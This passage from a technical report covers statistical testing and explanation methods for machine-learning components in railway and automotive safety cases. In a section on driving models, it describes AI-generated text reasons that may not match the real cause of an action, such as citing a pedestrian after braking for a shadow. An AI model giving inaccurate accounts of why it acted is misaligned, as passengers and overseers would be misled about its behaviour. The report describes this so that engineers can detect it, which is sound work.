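All these calculations assume that the test inputs come from the operational profile. Wiesbrock illustrates the assumption with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%. Another, who uses 100 pictures of cats and 900 of dogs, measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the classifier's accuracy on the country's cats and dogs is 4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% = 90.7%.

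If the developer had promised 90% in Germany, the second tester would have wrongly rejected the classifier. Both testers ran their tests correctly, and more pictures in the same proportions would not have helped.

Testers can detect the problem by breaking the results down by condition. If conditions have different failure rates and occur in different proportions in the test set and in field records, the overall score is wrong. Testers can correct it by weighting each class by its real frequency, and both testers in the example would then get 90.7%. The weighted result is less certain, though, because the first tester's 100 dogs now determine 43% of the score.

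Tests designed to provoke failures have the same limitation, because they deliberately include a higher proportion of hard cases than occurs in operation. Their failure rate is useful for finding weaknesses but does not estimate the failure probability in operation.

A correctly weighted average can still hide a dangerous condition. Herd and colleagues tested a detector on street scenes and measured its recall, the share of real objects it reports. Its overall recall for people was 65%, about the same as on clear days, but in fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22 people. With so few observations, the true recall in those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, but even 45% is far below the average.

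In Wiesbrock's example, a system may miss at most 1 person in 10⁸. It misses light-skinned people with probability 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people with probability 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸ and the system meets the requirement, even though it misses dark-skinned people twice as often as the limit allows. The claim therefore has to apply to each group separately, and each group needs a full set of tests.

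### Building a profile with a probabilistic ontology

For dogs and cats, the profile is a single ratio. For a train obstacle detector, it must cover combinations of weather, light, track, signals and traffic, and nobody has a table of how often each combination occurs. Wiesbrock proposes building one from a probabilistically extended ontology. An ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur in the ODD, with their properties and the relations between them.

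Engineers first list the entities, such as track sections, signals and vehicles on crossing roads. They divide each property into classes, for example wind into calm, weak, moderate and strong. Choosing one class for each property gives an abstract test case, such as a curved regional line in heavy rain with a car approaching a crossing.

The engineers then record how often each class occurs, regardless of the others. Weather services publish how often it rains heavily, and railway institutes can supply the proportions of urban, regional, freight and high-speed lines. These figures are much easier to find than the frequency of a combination, such as a strong wind on a curved freight line at dusk.

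The engineers then describe which properties depend on each other. Some dependencies are strict (it does not snow in warm weather), while others are tendencies (high-speed lines usually have gentler curves). The engineers can state how loosely each tendency holds.

An algorithm then calculates the frequency of every combination, keeping the individual frequencies unchanged and following the stated dependencies as closely as possible. Suppose half of all days are cold, it snows on 10% of days, and it snows only on cold days. If snow and temperature were independent, 5% of days would be both warm and snowy. The algorithm moves that snow to cold days while keeping half of all days cold, so 10% of days are cold and snowy, 40% are cold without snow and 50% are warm without snow.

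Finally, the testers draw abstract cases at random according to these frequencies and fill in concrete values. For example, "fast" may stand for 50 to 150 km/h, and the computer might pick 87 km/h. A simulator can turn the concrete case into images for the detector.

The engineers should keep dividing classes until the failure probability is roughly the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly achievable in practice, but argues that a rough model is better than none. The freight-train study uses a coupon-collector test to check whether random sampling has reached every class.

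An experiment by Wiesbrock and Großmann supports the argument for rough models. They tested a classifier for pedestrian pictures, which had a stated accuracy of about 95.5%, on pictures selected in several ways. When they chose all combinations of properties equally often, the measured accuracy differed considerably from the stated one. It came much closer when they matched the frequency of each property, and closer still when they also modelled the dependencies between properties.

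The reference value in that experiment was the accuracy on an existing data set, so the result does not show that such a model can match a real railway. The railway model in the 2026 report is also a simple demonstration in which cars do not slow down as they approach a crossing. An operator would have to compare the model with field records before relying on it.

Field records leave some uncertainty too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) replaces each frequency with a range. If m of M recorded encounters happen in heavy rain, the share of rain lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to prior assumptions. With 5 rainy encounters out of 50 and s = 2, the range is 9.6% to 13.5%. The detector from the earlier example, which misses 1% of obstacles in dry weather and 20% in heavy rain, would then miss between 2.8% and 3.6%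 overall. This range does not include ordinary sampling error, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Independent tests

Independence fails when many tests share a cause of failure. The usual symptom is that failures cluster in a few scenes, days or places.

Tunctürk and colleagues tested three language models that read official hazard statements for chemicals. They submitted each of nine substances ten times to each model and obtained 267 usable answers in total. One model failed 7 times, always on the same substance. Because repeated answers about one substance may not be independent, they put the effective number of independent tests between 9 and 267. When they counted substances instead of answers, the upper end of their estimate for the best model's failure probability rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

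Statisticians often correct for clusters by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tests per cluster and r is the correlation between them. Suppose a tester has 3,000 video frames, 30 from each of 100 scenes, with a correlation of 0.5. These are equivalent to about 194 independent tests. If the detector passes them all, the 95% bound on its failure probability is about 1.5%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 frames were independent.

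A tester cannot use a test without failures to see whether failures cluster or to calculate their correlation. It is safest to count scenes or journeys instead of frames.

### A fixed model and unseen data

A test result applies only to the version tested. New weights, a different decision threshold or a new camera can all change the failure probability. To detect a change, testers can run the same inputs at the start and end of the test campaign and compare the outputs. This check is especially important when another company hosts the model. Tunctürk and colleagues accessed two of their models by general names rather than dated versions, so the provider could have replaced either one between calls.

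The test data must also have played no part in development. Developers can break this rule without training on the data, for example by trying 20 versions of a detector on the same 2,995 tests and keeping whichever passes without a failure. Even if every version has a true failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per test, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes every test. A typical sign of this problem is that the chosen version does clearly worse on newly collected data.

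Wiesbrock and Großmann point out that testing a model on data held out from the training set cannot expose gaps or imbalances in the data set as a whole.

### A reliable test oracle

Errors in the test oracle matter most when the target is strict. If the labellers and the detector overlook the same 0.2% of obstacles, the test doesn't count those misses, even though they alone are double a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Labelling errors can also make a correct detection look like a failure. Testers can look for both kinds of error by having a second group label a sample independently and examining every disagreement.

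For some components, nobody can observe the right answer. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor that can override a car's planned movement. Later recordings usually show whether the monitor was right to let a plan go ahead, but a safe outcome after it brakes does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, so the test result depends on the simulation.

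### Discounting a good result

Testers rarely meet all these conditions perfectly, so they need a way to reduce their confidence in a good result. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use subjective logic, a method of calculation that keeps lack of knowledge separate from evidence of failure. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r passes and s failures, the formulas are:

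- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional starting weight. With no tests at all, uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as results accumulate.

Suppose a detector finds 39,800 of 40,000 obstacles, a recall of 99.5%. Experts check 1,998 of the labels and find 8 wrong, so belief in the labels is 1,990 / 2,000 = 0.995. Reviewers compare the test set with 998 situations from the operational profile and judge that it covers 990 of them adequately, so belief in its representativeness is 990 / 1,000 = 0.99.

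The discounting step multiplies the detector's belief and disbelief by the belief in the supporting evidence and moves the remainder to uncertainty. To get a single figure for recall, the assessor adds half the uncertainty to the belief, which treats the unknown part as equally likely to be good or bad.

| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Adjusted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 99.50% | 0.50% | below 0.01% | 99.50% |
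| After allowing for label errors | 99.00% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 99.25% |
| After allowing for doubtful representativeness | 98.01% | 0.49% | 1.50% | 98.76% |

The expected share of missed obstacles has risen from 0.5% to 1.24%, although the detector and its test results are the same. More tests of the same kind would hardly change this estimate, because nearly all the uncertainty now comes from the labels and the choice of scenes.

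Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* describes a smaller version of this effect in Herd and Burton's work. A measured recall of 98% became a conservative estimate of 96%. The estimate fell to about 95% once the calculation included the model's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right).

The adjusted figure depends on the assessor's judgement of how much uncertainty to count as failure. Counting all of it would give a recall of 98.01% in the example above. Also, eight wrong labels don't show that the detector missed those eight obstacles. The discount is better suited to comparing sources of doubt than to proving a strict target. With 1.5% uncertainty, the adjusted miss rate cannot fall below 0.75%, which is 30 times a target of 1 in 4,000.

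### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors often know something about a component before testing it, for example that the same team's earlier detectors performed well. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge in a starting assumption called a prior. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure probability, and few assessors could justify all of those assignments.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend. The method then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior compatible with those beliefs gives after the tests.

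Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a detector fails at most 1 time in 10,000, and wants 95% confidence that it fails at most 1 time in 1,000. The worst prior makes a clean test record as uninformative as possible. It places the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst of the good values, and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, the best of the bad ones. After n tests without a failure, the confidence is:

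0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence reaches 95% after about 830 tests, compared with 2,995 for an assessor who uses no prior knowledge. Starting with only 50% confidence would require about 3,270 tests, so the saving depends on good evidence for the initial 90%.

One failure changes the result drastically. Under what is now the worst prior, a good detector would almost never fail, so the failure is strong evidence that this detector is bad. The assessor can regain confidence in the detector only if they can state a lower limit on the failure probability. If that limit is one in a million, the assessor needs about 7,700 tests in total, including the one that failed.

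Salako and Muhammad examine what happens when records show that a failure occurred but not its type. Their example is a monitor that should raise an alarm in unsafe driving conditions and can fail by missing a danger or raising a false alarm. The assessor is initially 90% confident that the monitor fails in at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its decisions, and wants to be 95% confident in a claimed limit after the tests.

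Omitting the type of failure from the records makes no difference as long as there are no failures. Suppose the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. To regain 95% confidence, the assessor needs roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions if the records omit the type of failure, but about 10¹³ if they include it. The 10¹³ figure also assumes that neither type of failure can have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵.

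Without such a limit for each type, no number of correct decisions is enough, because the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor's only errors would be false alarms. If this monitor misses a danger, it might therefore not be a good one, and further correct decisions cannot remove that doubt.

An assessor with incomplete records can easily think they are being cautious when they are not. For such cases, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. With two unlabelled failures, the combinations are two misses, two false alarms, or one of each. Their example uses far too many decisions for a real test programme, but a developer can act on the finding with little effort by recording the type of every failure.

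They also examine what happens when the assessor is not certain that the tests are independent. The worst-case confidence at first rises as tests without failures accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run of successes can mean that the conditions stayed easy throughout, in which case more driving on the same quiet road would add little evidence.

### A statistical certificate for a black box

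A regulator might prefer a standard procedure that ends in a pass or a fail. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes one with two stages. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes the component must withstand, such as glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise. The developer then uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. The component passes if this bound does not exceed the authority's limit.

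RoMA starts from one image and makes many randomly altered copies within the permitted range. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the network gives any wrong answer. It checks whether these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and rescales them if they do not. It then uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many images of one category, such as pedestrians, and averages the results. It adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can lie from the true value.

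The procedure doesn't need access to the network's weights, but it needs the confidence scores, so it cannot test a component that reports only a label. In one comparison Levy and Perl cite, RoMA's results for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks were within 1% of exact calculations. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

That accuracy is not enough for the strictest targets. Levy and Perl use a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour in their example of an emergency braking system. On a normal curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to values about six standard deviations from the average. A thousand altered images will produce hardly any values beyond three standard deviations, so a good fit in the middle of the curve provides little evidence about the fit at six. For some inputs, such as text with typing errors, the scores often do not follow a normal curve, and the formal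 guarantee no longer holds.

The sampling margin is an even bigger obstacle. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, images. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. They use a braking example to explain the procedure but report no measured failure rate for it.

gRoMA also alters only images that the network already classifies correctly. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original picture, that miss never enters the average. The result therefore measures how well correct answers withstand disturbance, and the developer still has to measure how often the network is wrong to begin with. The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range either.

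The method is more practical for a modest claim about robustness. With a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, the same inequality requires about 23,000 images. An engineer could use this result to support a sub-claim that glare rarely turns a correct detection into a miss, if the simulated glare resembles what the camera receives on the road.

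## Explanation methods and what each one shows

Engineers use explanation methods to look for the causes of failures found in testing. These methods compute different things, so one that suits a particular sub-claim may be useless for another.

A local explanation explains the model's output for one input, such as the frame in which the detector missed a cyclist. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a set of inputs. Neither kind counts as evidence until someone has checked that it is faithful to the model.

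### Gradients and relevance

Attribution methods divide a model's output score among the parts of its input. For an image, the result is usually a heat map. The engineer first has to choose which output score to explain, because the method divides up a single number, f(x). If an object detector misses a person, there is no bounding box to explain, so the engineer can use the "person" score at the person's location.

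The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the score changes as pixel i gets slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel.

Gradients are misleading when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example in which the score depends on a single input x. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for the score even though it is the only input. The same can happen with a person detector whose score has already levelled off, because a slightly clearer outline no longer raises the score.

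Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along a straight line from there to the real input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half, so it averages 0.5. The contribution of the input x is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole rise in the score. The contributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′). The calculation takes 20 to 300 calls to the network and needs access to its gradients.

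A feature attribution depends on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with f = x₁x₂, a score that is high only when both cues are present. When both cues equal 1 and the baseline is (0, 0), each cue gets 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first cue gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both attributions are correct, but each compares the input with a different baseline.

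If the baseline is a black image, any black pixel in the photograph has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets no credit, however much the network relies on it. In obstacle detection, the heat map therefore cannot show that the network recognised a person by their black coat. Repeating the calculation with a white or blurred baseline would help to reveal this.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit's share goes to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. In the basic version, the relevance R of unit i is:

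Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. The total relevance is meant to stay the same from layer to layer. LRP requires both the weights and the activations.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can produce different heat maps for two networks that give identical outputs for every input. When a supplier rebuilds a network to run on a vehicle's processor, the heat map may therefore change even if the network's behaviour stays the same. An engineer who uses LRP in a safety argument should apply it to the version that will run in the vehicle.

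### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. For an AI component, the players are the input features and the payout is the component's score. The engineer adds the features one at a time, notes how much each one changes the score, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

Suppose a detector receives a picture of an obstacle on the track. The engineer hides the object's shape, the background or both, and records these scores:

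| Visible features | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Object shape only | 0.3 |
| Background only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If the shape comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.2. If it comes after the background, it raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9, a gain of 0.3. The shape's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.25. The background adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.55. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither.

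The background contributes more than twice as much as the object, which suggests that the detector relies on the background. Based on the four scores, if the detector reports an obstacle whenever the score is above 0.5, it may raise a false alarm on an empty track with this background and may miss the same object in an unfamiliar place. The engineer can check both possibilities with new photographs.

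For d features, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are visible. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for each of the 2ᵈ sets of d features. Twenty image patches require about a million scores, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. Engineers can sample random orders instead, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. If every pixel of a 100 × 100 image is a separate feature, a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, so engineers usually group pixels into patches. KernelSHAP, a widely used sampling method, needs only inputs and output scores.

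The engineer also has to decide how to hide a feature. Covering an object with a grey patch produces a picture unlike anything in the training data, so the network's score may be partly due to the patch itself. The engineer can instead fill the gap with content that usually accompanies the visible features. The two approaches are guaranteed to give the same result only when the features are independent. In a clinical model, for example, temperature and heart rate tend to rise together, so replacing one with an average value can produce a combination that patients hardly ever have.

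### Minimal sufficient inputs

Sometimes it is more useful to know how little of an image the network needs. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the original label when all other pixels are set to a background colour. "Minimal" means that no pixel in the set is redundant. One image can have several such sets, of different sizes.

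DeepCover approximates an explanation because finding an exact one would take far too long. It makes 2,000 copies of the image with random pixels masked and records whether the network gives each copy the original label. It then ranks the pixels with formulas that software engineers use to locate bugs, based on how often the label stays the same when a pixel is visible and when it is masked. Finally, it adds pixels to a blank image in order of rank until the network gives the original label. The method requires only the network's labels.

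In a trial of DeepCover on 1,000 images, nearly 40% of the photographs needed no more than a tenth of their pixels for the network to give the same label. In another case, a network correctly labelled a picture "cowboy hat", which an accuracy test would have counted as a success, but the pixels DeepCover selected showed the wearer's face rather than the hat.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) describes a later black-box method that divides the image into random regions, repeatedly refines them to find the parts responsible for the label, and averages the results over many divisions. It then adds pixels in order of rank, as DeepCover does.

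A set of pixels can be sufficient for a label without being necessary. If a high-visibility vest alone is enough for the label "person", the person's outline may also be enough, in which case the detector would still recognise people without vests. The tester has to remove the vest to find out. Engineers can also compare the pixel sets of two detection channels to see whether both depend on the same part of the scene.

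Formal versions replace trial runs with a mathematical proof. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls a set S of inputs sufficient if the label stays the same whatever values the other inputs take within a stated range. If each of the other inputs may differ from its original value by up to ε, the condition is:

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ where x′ᵢ = xᵢ if i is in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε if it is not

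A program called a verifier uses the network's weights to try to prove this for all such inputs at once. De Palma and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, demonstrate the procedure on a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine measurements per patient. They let one more measurement vary at each step. The first five could vary together without changing the result. When the sixth varied too, the verifier found a combination that changed the result, so the sixth had to stay fixed. The verifier ran out of time on the seventh.

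Earlier methods would include the seventh measurement in the explanation as if it were known to matter. De Palma and Urban place it in a separate "unknown" group. An assessor needs this distinction because a large explanation may otherwise mean only that the verifier was too slow.

The methods are getting faster. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) took about 7 seconds per image to explain the outputs of a traffic-sign network, compared with 185 seconds for an earlier method. Its explanations averaged 322 pixels, against 338. It also produced the first formal explanations for a small residual network, a more complex design, but the images were only 32 × 32 pixels, and a high-definition video frame holds about 2,000 times as many values.

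These proofs cover only small changes. In the traffic-sign experiment, each pixel outside the explanation could vary by at most 0.01, or 1% of the brightness range on the usual 0-to-1 scale. Such a proof could support a sub-claim about slight sensor noise, but fog or a sticker on the sign would change many pixels by far more.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that changes the output. Given an input x, the engineer searches for the x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) while satisfying class(x′) ≠ class(x). Trial and error is enough, although access to gradients makes the search faster.

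Suppose a clinical model flags a patient with a heart rate of 118 for possible sepsis, and the flag disappears at 112 if nothing else changes. The clinician learns that this is a borderline case for the model. The result is not treatment advice, because slowing the heart with a drug would not treat the infection.

For images, the smallest change that alters a network's output is often too small to see. *Towards Certification of Deep Learning* (Huang, 2022) presents nearly the same calculation as an attack that looks for the smallest disturbance that makes a network give a chosen wrong label. Finding such a disturbance shows that the network is fragile but reveals little about what it normally relies on.

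Engineers therefore get more useful answers when they restrict the search to changes that could happen on the road or track, such as a different coat, rain, or brake lights that are off. If such a change turns a detection into a miss, they can repeat the change in many matched scenes, as in the earlier brake-light example.

### Concepts and common strategies

Heat maps help little with a condition such as rain, which affects the whole image. An engineer can test whether a network represents rain by collecting pictures with and without it, recording the activations in one layer, and training a linear classifier to separate the two groups. If the classifier works on new pictures, the layer contains information about rain. The direction in which the two groups differ is called a concept activation vector, and the gradient along it shows whether more "rain" would raise or lower the network's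 score for "person".

The network may hold this information without using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore treats such results as correlations unless someone also intervenes. For example, the engineer could shift the activations along the rain direction and check whether the detector starts to miss people.

Comparing many heat maps is another way to get beyond single images. An engineer who finds nothing odd in 50 heat maps has learned little about the other 50,000 images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also argues that individual heat maps cannot show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Researchers use the name for models that get the right answer through a shortcut.

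Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), described in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), groups similar heat maps. The engineer computes an LRP heat map for every image in a class, measures how similar each pair is, and runs a clustering algorithm on the results. Each group may represent a different strategy used by the model. If one group of "person" heat maps is concentrated on vests, the engineer knows which shortcut to test and roughly how many images it affects.

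SpRAy separated phases of play in recordings of the computer game Video Pinball that were harder to see when the researchers clustered the game frames directly. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a score for how clearly the groups in each class separate. This score helps the engineer decide which of hundreds of classes to inspect first.

Clustering can only find strategies that the model uses on the available images. It works best when the shortcut always appears in the same place, such as a watermark in one corner. The algorithm may treat two heat maps as quite different if they highlight vests on opposite sides of the picture, so it makes sense to crop the maps to the detected person before clustering.

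### Surrogate models

Some explanation methods use surrogate models, which imitate the component. LIME fits a surrogate to the component's behaviour near a single input, but Huang shows that it can give different explanations of the same prediction. An engineer can also train a small decision tree on the component's outputs for a whole data set to get a readable summary of the component's usual behaviour.

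A model that imitates an AI component is a poor guide to the component's rare failures. Suppose a decision tree gives the same output as a detector on 98% of inputs, and the detector's target is fewer than 1 miss in 1,000. The tree disagrees with the detector on 2% of inputs, which is 20 times the limit on misses, so the dangerous cases could all be among the inputs where the two disagree.

Other surrogates use readable conditions, such as fog density, distance or time of day, rather than pixels to predict when the component will make errors. The engineer needs test results with known right answers but not the network's weights. For example, a surrogate might predict that the component will often miss objects more than 80 metres away in fog. This could help the engineer set the limits of the ODD or decide where to test next.

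In *Safety Assessment* (2022), Kurzidem, Misik and colleagues trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict the confidence of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, and how far its boxes would be out of position or the wrong size. The predictions of confidence were reliable only within certain limits, and the predictions of box errors only when the errors were small. The unreliable predictions of large box errors are a serious weakness for safety work, where engineers most need warning of such errors.

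A forest of hundreds of trees is also hard to read. Engineers can calculate exact Shapley values for it with TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of the trees to avoid trying every set of features. These values measure how much each condition contributed to a predicted error.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its output. Researchers look for features, which are internal patterns that stand for something recognisable, and circuits, which are connected features that carry out a task. To check a suspected circuit, they switch off or replace some of its activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

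Single units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train another network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent the activations as combinations of many features, with only a few active at a time. Sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features from large language models, although some of these features may not affect the output.

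Circuit research began with convolutional networks, which scan images with small filters and are common in vehicle cameras. Most later work has been on language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which covers research up to mid-2026, reports that large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks are still limited. These networks' circuits may be easier to separate because their filters work on small areas of the image, but this needs more research.

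For vehicles, showing that an analysis is complete is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time. Researchers may find one of the network's routes from input to output and miss others. One method can take thousands of GPU hours on a language model with nine billion weights, but object detectors often have only tens of millions of weights and so should take less time.

For now, the most realistic use of feature analysis in a vehicle project is to test a particular suspicion, such as that a detector relies on reflective vests to recognise people. If heat maps highlight the vest, an engineer could look for features inside the model that respond to reflective material, switch them off and rerun the tests. If detections then fell sharply for people with vests but not for people without them, that would support the suspicion.

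Failing to find such a feature would not prove that the detector ignores vests, because a sparse autoencoder only approximates the original network and may leave out something the network uses.

### Text reasons from driving models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions. Many also produce text, such as "slowing down for a pedestrian". This text is another output of the same trained network, so it may not give the real reason for an action, even though it sounds like an explanation. For example, the car could brake because of a shadow while the text mentions a pedestrian on the pavement.

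In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) treat the commentary as an output in their safety analysis of the SimLingo model. They list it as one of the system's functions, alongside processing camera images and rejecting dangerous instructions, and consider how each function could fail. They also note that such text can make passengers feel safer, which would be harmful if the text were often wrong.

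Samek and Schmid (2025) similarly warn in *Nachvollziehbare KI*, a German white paper on explainable AI, that a chatbot's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong for the same reasons as the answer itself.

Engineers can check whether the text describes the scene correctly by comparing it with labelled recordings and calculating an error rate. To check whether it gives the real reason for an action, they have to change the stated cause and see whether the action changes. For example, if the stated cause is a pedestrian, they can remove the pedestrian from the scene. If the car still brakes in the same way, the pedestrian was not needed for the braking. Even a model that writes its reason before it chooses an action needs this second test, because the action may not depend on the text.

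### Using a readable model from the start

All the methods above explain a complex model after training. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a points-based risk score. The explanation is then the model's own calculation, so it cannot be unfaithful to the model. Samek and Schmid recommend checking whether such a model would be adequate before choosing a complex one. They also warn that decision trees and regression models with many variables are hard to interpret. A readable model still needs the same black-box tests as a neural network.

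The loss in accuracy depends on the task, and it may be small for a model that uses a few well-chosen measurements. Camera images are too complex for a small decision tree, but one compromise is a concept bottleneck model. In this kind of model, a neural network estimates concepts that people have named, such as "has wheels" or "is on the track", and a simpler model computes the final output from only those estimates.

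According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, these models often lose accuracy when the chosen concepts leave out something important. Newer versions recover the accuracy by passing extra information alongside the concepts, but people cannot read that information. Other designs restrict the network's structure, for example by allowing only a few active connections. These also lose accuracy, but larger versions can recover it.

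A concept bottleneck is only partly readable, because the step from pixels to concepts is still an ordinary neural network. Its main advantage is that a tester can measure a failure rate for each concept. If the model misses an obstacle, the tester can see whether it failed to recognise the object or wrongly placed it beside the track.

For a safety case, a readable model has to meet the target derived from the hazard, but it doesn't have to be as accurate as the best alternative. Engineers can train a readable model and a complex one and test them on the same independent data. If the readable model meets the target with the required confidence, a small gain in accuracy may not justify the extra work of explaining the complex one. Readability does not make up for missed obstacles or patients if the model falls short of the target.

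### Choosing a method

The sub-claims in this table still need tests to support them.

| Method | Access needed | Local or global | Sub-claim it can bear on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients and integrated gradients | Gradients | Local | The score depends mainly on the object |
| LRP | Weights and activations | Local | The score depends mainly on the object |
| Shapley values | Inputs and scores | Local | The object contributes more than the background |
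| Minimal sufficient pixels | Inputs and labels | Local | The object alone is enough for the correct label |
| Formally proved sufficient inputs | Weights | Local | Small changes elsewhere in the image cannot change the label |
| Counterfactuals | Inputs and outputs; gradients help | Local | A stated realistic change does not flip the output |
| Concept activation vectors | Activations and gradients | Global | The network registers a condition such as rain |
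| Clustered heat maps | Weights and activations, with LRP | Global, for one data set | No common shortcut appears in the data set |
| Surrogate that imitates the component | Inputs and outputs | Either | The component's usual behaviour follows sensible rules |
| Surrogate that predicts errors | Inputs, outputs and right answers | Global | Failures are concentrated in stated conditions |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Weights and activations | Either | A particular internal feature affects the output |
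| Text reasons | Text and actions | Local | The commentary describes the scene correctly |
| Readable model | The model itself | Global | Every rule is acceptable to experts in the field |

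## Checking that an explanation can count as evidence

A heat map can look convincing even when it doesn't match what the network does. Before relying on an explanation in a safety argument, engineers need to show that the explanation meets five conditions. The pass marks in this table are suggested starting points, not values from a standard.

| Condition | Test | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
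| The explanation is faithful | Cover or restore the highlighted parts of the image | In 95% of images, covering the top-ranked tenth lowers the score more than covering a random tenth |
| | Randomise the network's weights | The new map is at most weakly similar to the old one |
| It is stable | Make harmless changes to the input | At least 8 of the 10 top-ranked patches stay the same |
| It covers the relevant inputs | Sample inputs at random within each condition named in the claim | At least 300 inputs per condition, plus every known failure |
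| Its reader can tell a sound model from a flawed one | Mix models that have planted shortcuts with clean ones | The reader finds all of 29 flawed models and accuses none of 29 clean ones |
| It bears on a stated sub-claim | Write down beforehand which result would refute the sub-claim | Such a result exists, and a test of the model's behaviour can confirm it |

### Covering and restoring parts of the image

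A deletion test checks faithfulness by covering the parts of the image that the explanation ranks highest. Suppose a detector's "person" score is 0.90 and falls to 0.30 when the engineer covers the top-ranked tenth of the image, but only to 0.85 when they cover a random tenth. The explanation has then highlighted a region that the network's score depends on.

An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the top-ranked parts first. If the explanation is faithful, the score should rise quickly. Engineers need both tests because either of two cues may be enough for a detection. If a network recognises people by either the vest or the outline, covering the vest barely lowers the score, but adding the vest to a blank image raises it at once.

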